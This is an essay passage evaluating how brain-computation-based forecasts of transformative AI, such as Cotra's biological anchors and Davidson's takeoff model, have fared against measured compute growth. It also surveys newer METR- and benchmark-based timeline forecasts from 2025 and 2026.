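The total also doesn't show how differently Llama and a child learn. Training a network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the total implies that Llama 3.1 405B processed about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. At the reading speed Cotra assumed for GPT-3, that is about 5,000 lifetimes of reading. For each second of reading, training the model takes less than a hundredth of the computation a brain performs in a second. Llama therefore learned with much less computation per second than a child but from thousands of times more experience, although counting only reading leaves out everything a child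 sees, hears and touches. The same level of performance may be realizable in both ways, but that gives us no reason to expect the two totals to match.

No known training run has reached the adjusted lifetime median of 10^28. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, however, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of four to eight since 2020, to only a few times the computation used to train Grok 4. A model that passed this median might still not be transformative. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only a 5% probability of being the right one, and thought that if it was, this much computation had an even chance of being enough.

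The lowest neural-network median, 10^31 FLOP, is 20,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4, yet current models can often do tasks such as Carlsmith's software problem. Model size could explain most of this difference. Suppose the best models have 10^12 active parameters and use 10^13 FLOP per second of experience. They would then have 300 times fewer parameters than Cotra assumed and use 1,000 times less computation per second. Under her rule, models with fewer parameters also need fewer attempts to train, which reduces the total by another factor of about 100. The short-horizon median would then fall from 10^31 to about 10^26 FLOP, close to what developers now use.

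This is only a rough check, because the sizes are guesses and the models can't yet do everything Cotra had in mind. But it suggests that, for the tasks models do well, her estimate was too high mainly because she started from the computation the brain uses, which is a problem with premise 4. Her rule for estimating training computation from the computation needed to run a system may have been roughly right. We would also expect the models to be weak at long tasks if long horizons increase the computation needed for training.

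Computation alone also doesn't determine how good a model is. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

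## How brain-based forecasts have fared and what timeline models use now

According to premise 6, computation is the limiting factor, so human-level AI will arrive about when somebody can afford to train it. Nobody can check that prediction yet, because no system can do everything a person can. But forecasters have revised their dates several times since 2020, and the revisions help show which assumptions were wrong.

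### Forecast dates since 1988

Accounts of older forecasts differ. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. But in his books from those years, Moravec expected affordable computers with the power of a brain in about 2020 to 2030. The 2010 date may refer to more expensive computers, which can reach the same speed years earlier. The post also says that Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s in about 2000.

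In 2020, Cotra estimated a 50% chance that developers could afford to train transformative AI by around 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved that median to about 2040 and gave probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast mainly because she had lowered the bar for calling AI transformative, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen the field progress surprisingly fast, rather than because she had a new estimate of the brain's computation.

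In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model that took its training requirement from Cotra's report, about 10^35 FLOP according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over some of the work of AI research and so speed up the development of later systems. On Open Philanthropy's page for the 2023 report, Davidson guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. The model's median time for crossing this gap is three years, which implies that effective compute grows more than 20-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten gives the model's median date for full automation as 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives 2040.

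### The error in the growth rate

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If developers use twice as many FLOP, and better algorithms halve the FLOP needed for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. They had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but algorithmic efficiency had grown 3-fold a year rather than the 1.3-fold they expected, which accounts for a factor of 2.3 in a gap of about three. Developers had also lengthened their training runs, which neither forecast allowed for. Crox's own comparison, which used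 the settings in Davidson's interactive model, shows a wider gap, with 12-fold growth against a forecast of 2.5-fold.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less training computation than AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, to reach the same performance. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that nobody has trained.

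Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been far too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, this was because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the estimate was too low. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for quantities that were not well known.

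Astral Codex Ten concludes that one bad parameter ruined a good model, since Davidson's model gives about 2030 with the corrected numbers. Crox's calculation only partly supports this, because he made two changes:

- **Growth rates:** using Epoch AI's figures for computation and algorithms moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.
- **Training requirement:** Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He combined this with Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute full automation needs, and got a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. By itself, this moved the date to 2032.

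The two changes together gave late 2028. Crox's headline date of 2030 averages three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. So about half of the revision came from replacing the brain-based requirement with one 5,000 times lower, which Crox derived from what AI systems could already do. With the brain-based requirement and the right growth rates, the model would still have given a date several years later than Crox's new one.

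A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests, less charitably, that the original error may have come from social pressure to give a reasonable-sounding date, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, other inputs might have changed to preserve that date. Nobody can check this, but the model's inputs were flexible enough to allow it. For example, Cotra increased the lifetime anchor by an amount she admitted was arbitrary, and that increase equalled more than five years of growth at the rate she expected.

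### Was computation the limiting factor?

Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra was right about the most contentious part of her forecast, because improvement since 2020 has come from larger data centres and steady gains in efficiency, and no wholly new approach to AI has replaced the one she assumed. Yudkowsky had distrusted the anchors and expected new ideas to make her calculations irrelevant. Critics of this defence point to "reasoning" models, which since 2024 have improved their answers by computing for longer before they reply. They consider this the kind of change Yudkowsky expected, because it raised performance without a matching increase in model size.

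Testing premise 6 with effective compute also favors the premise, because effective compute includes improvements in how computation is used. On a logarithmic scale, this algorithmic progress supplied 46% of the growth in effective compute since 2020. The claim that AI improves as effective compute rises is therefore partly the claim that AI improves as researchers learn to build it better. The claim behind the early forecasts was stronger, because they were based only on the price of hardware.

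But the two sources of growth may not be independent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a team at the University of Chicago, which found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate, so researchers couldn't discover them in small experiments and then scale them up. If that is still true, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in computation.

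### What the realizability dispute is worth in years

The growth rate also determines how much the dispute over the brain can matter to a date. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, a requirement ten times higher takes this much longer to reach:

delay in years = 1 / log₁₀(g)

Each tenfold increase in the training compute required adds a delay of 1.8 years at the expected growth rate of 3.6x per year, or just under one year at the measured rate of 10.7x. Each order of magnitude between two estimates of F, the FLOP/s that a brain model needs, adds one such delay if training compute rises in proportion to F, as it does for the human-lifetime anchor. If training compute rises with the square of F, because a larger model also needs more experience, the delay doubles.

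The table applies this to the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith finds plausible, and to the gap between his figure of 10^15 and 10^21, which he thinks has less than a 10% chance of being too low.

| Estimates of F | Training cost rises with | Delay at 10.7-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 and 10^17 | F | 4 years | 7 years | 13 years |
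| 10^13 and 10^17 | F² | 8 years | 14 years | 27 years |
| 10^15 and 10^21 | F | 6 years | 11 years | 20 years |
| 10^15 and 10^21 | F² | 12 years | 22 years | 40 years |

Under Cotra's own rule for neural networks, training compute grows as F^1.8 if the number of parameters grows in proportion to F, which is close to the F² rows.

Someone persuaded by Cao or Chirimuuta that the brain's chemistry matters might therefore raise a forecast's compute estimate from Carlsmith's 10^15 towards 10^21. At the recent growth rate, this would delay the date by 6 to 12 years. The evidence on premise 4, that AI built by other means will need about F, supports an earlier date. If the strongest models have about 10^12 active parameters, Cotra's estimate for training on short tasks falls by about five orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by five years at 10.7-fold growth and nine at 3.6-fold.

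The growth-rate error alone can shift a forecast by ten years. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP was 12 orders of magnitude away. With constant growth, training compute would cover that distance in 22 years at the expected rate and in 12 years at the measured rate. If the training compute required rises in proportion to F, Carlsmith's entire plausible range shifts the forecast by less than that ten-year difference.

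All of these delays become longer if growth slows. Crox thought computation could keep growing at its recent pace only until around 2030, when the data centres to train and run a new generation of AI would cost a single company hundreds of billions of dollars. He estimated that energy would become a serious constraint at training runs of about 10^29 FLOP, and chip production and data at about 10^30. Suppose a new estimate of F raises the training requirement by six orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year for four years after the original date but only doubles each year from then on. The first four years cover 4.1 orders of magnitude and the remaining 1.9 take another six years, so the delay is ten years instead of six. If growth stopped before developers reached the requirement, a higher F could postpone the date indefinitely.

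Lowering F has a limited effect, however, because developers who can already afford the training run are waiting only for software.

### What forecasters use now

Most current forecasts use measurements of what AI systems can do instead of comparisons with the brain. The most influential measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. The time those tasks take people is the model's time horizon, which differs from the training horizon in Cotra's report.

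Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that if the time horizon doubles every 170 days, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. That is 8.6 doublings, or a nearly 400-fold increase, which implies a starting horizon of about 26 minutes if a month means 167 working hours. Redwood Research had little confidence in extrapolating four years ahead, partly because the growth of computation would probably slow towards the end of that period.

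*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* still uses effective compute but sets the required amount from METR's measurements of coding tasks. The AI Futures Project explains that by 2025 benchmarks had become better evidence of this amount than comparisons with the brain. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the coders at a company developing advanced AI. The model then simulates how automated coding would speed up research, and how quickly AI would improve at choosing experiments and learning from them.

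These measurements also have problems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that the answer can change the forecast date a great deal. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how long this gain takes to double, then calculate when it will match the gain from an automated coder. They also consider AI companies' revenue.

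In November 2026 the group made its largest recent revision, mostly because of a METR study of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also concluded that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain the change, though the public version of its report omits the evidence. If METR is right, premise 6 has become less accurate, because progress increasingly depends on how much research AI can do.

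Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be. The increase of 0.7 is about 80% of an extra speed of 0.9. They use several methods to predict when companies will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI.

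| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's skill at choosing and learning from experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much people say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speed-up gained per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of AI that improves its own software | Some time in 2027 |
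| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the results that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

None of these methods uses an estimate of the brain's computation. The forecasters also apply their own judgement. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

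Several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, which makes their close agreement weaker evidence. METR also found that improvement could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. If AI's share of the acceleration is still 80%, then at 1.1 it would be adding only about 8% to the pace of progress.

Forecasts without a brain-based input have also been unstable. When the AI Futures Project introduced its new model in December 2025, its prediction for automated coding moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had brought his own median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The model also did not predict METR's result. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had assigned a probability below 4% to an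 acceleration as large as 1.7 by November. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures that year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

At least one recent model, Epoch AI's GATE, still uses estimates of the brain's computation. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE sets the training requirement for human-level AI by the same method as Cotra's report. With its median settings, GATE predicts 2034. But the approach has little place in the wider debate. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* has sections on revenue, METR's measurements, the automation of AI research and AI's attempts to run a business, but none on the brain. On her blog Planned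 Obsolescence, Cotra describes registering predictions about 2025 in a survey that asked about benchmarks, dangerous capabilities, revenue and public attention. The organisers chose the questions, so they are better evidence of what the field considers worth predicting than of Cotra's own methods.

### Does the record support the anchor?

The AI Futures Project thinks that brain-based forecasts have "a surprisingly good track record", and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are close to many current forecasts. But the current forecasts could be wrong too, so this agreement doesn't show that the older ones were right. Errors in the older forecasts may also have partly cancelled out, bringing their dates closer to current ones. Kurzweil ignored the cost of training, which made his date earlier, and assumed a budget of only $1,000, which made it later.

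Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra's anchors on different grounds, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours or days, would hardly have changed the result. Critics reply that averaging helps only when each guess comes from a method that works, so extreme guesses that happen to balance don't make the middle one reliable. The choice of anchor also matters more than the average suggests, since Cotra's medians for short and long tasks differ by seven orders of magnitude, or nearly 13 years at the growth rate she expected.

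A forecast of this kind needs a rate of growth and a target. The record since 2020 supports projecting effective compute, provided that forecasters measure algorithmic progress properly and allow for AI that speeds up research. It gives less support to taking the target from the brain. Crox's revised date depended on a much lower target, and the AI Futures Project now sets its target from benchmarks and the speed of research.

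In 2020, forecasters had few better sources for a target than the brain, since nobody had a long series of measurements like METR's. A brain-based target at least produced a date that people could discuss and correct. But when compute grows fast, the date depends little on the target. If effective compute had grown 10.7-fold every year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it would have passed Cotra's median for a human lifetime, 10^28, in about 2025, and would pass her median for the whole of evolution, 10^41, in about 2037. At that rate, changing the target by a factor of a trillion moves the date by less than 12 years.
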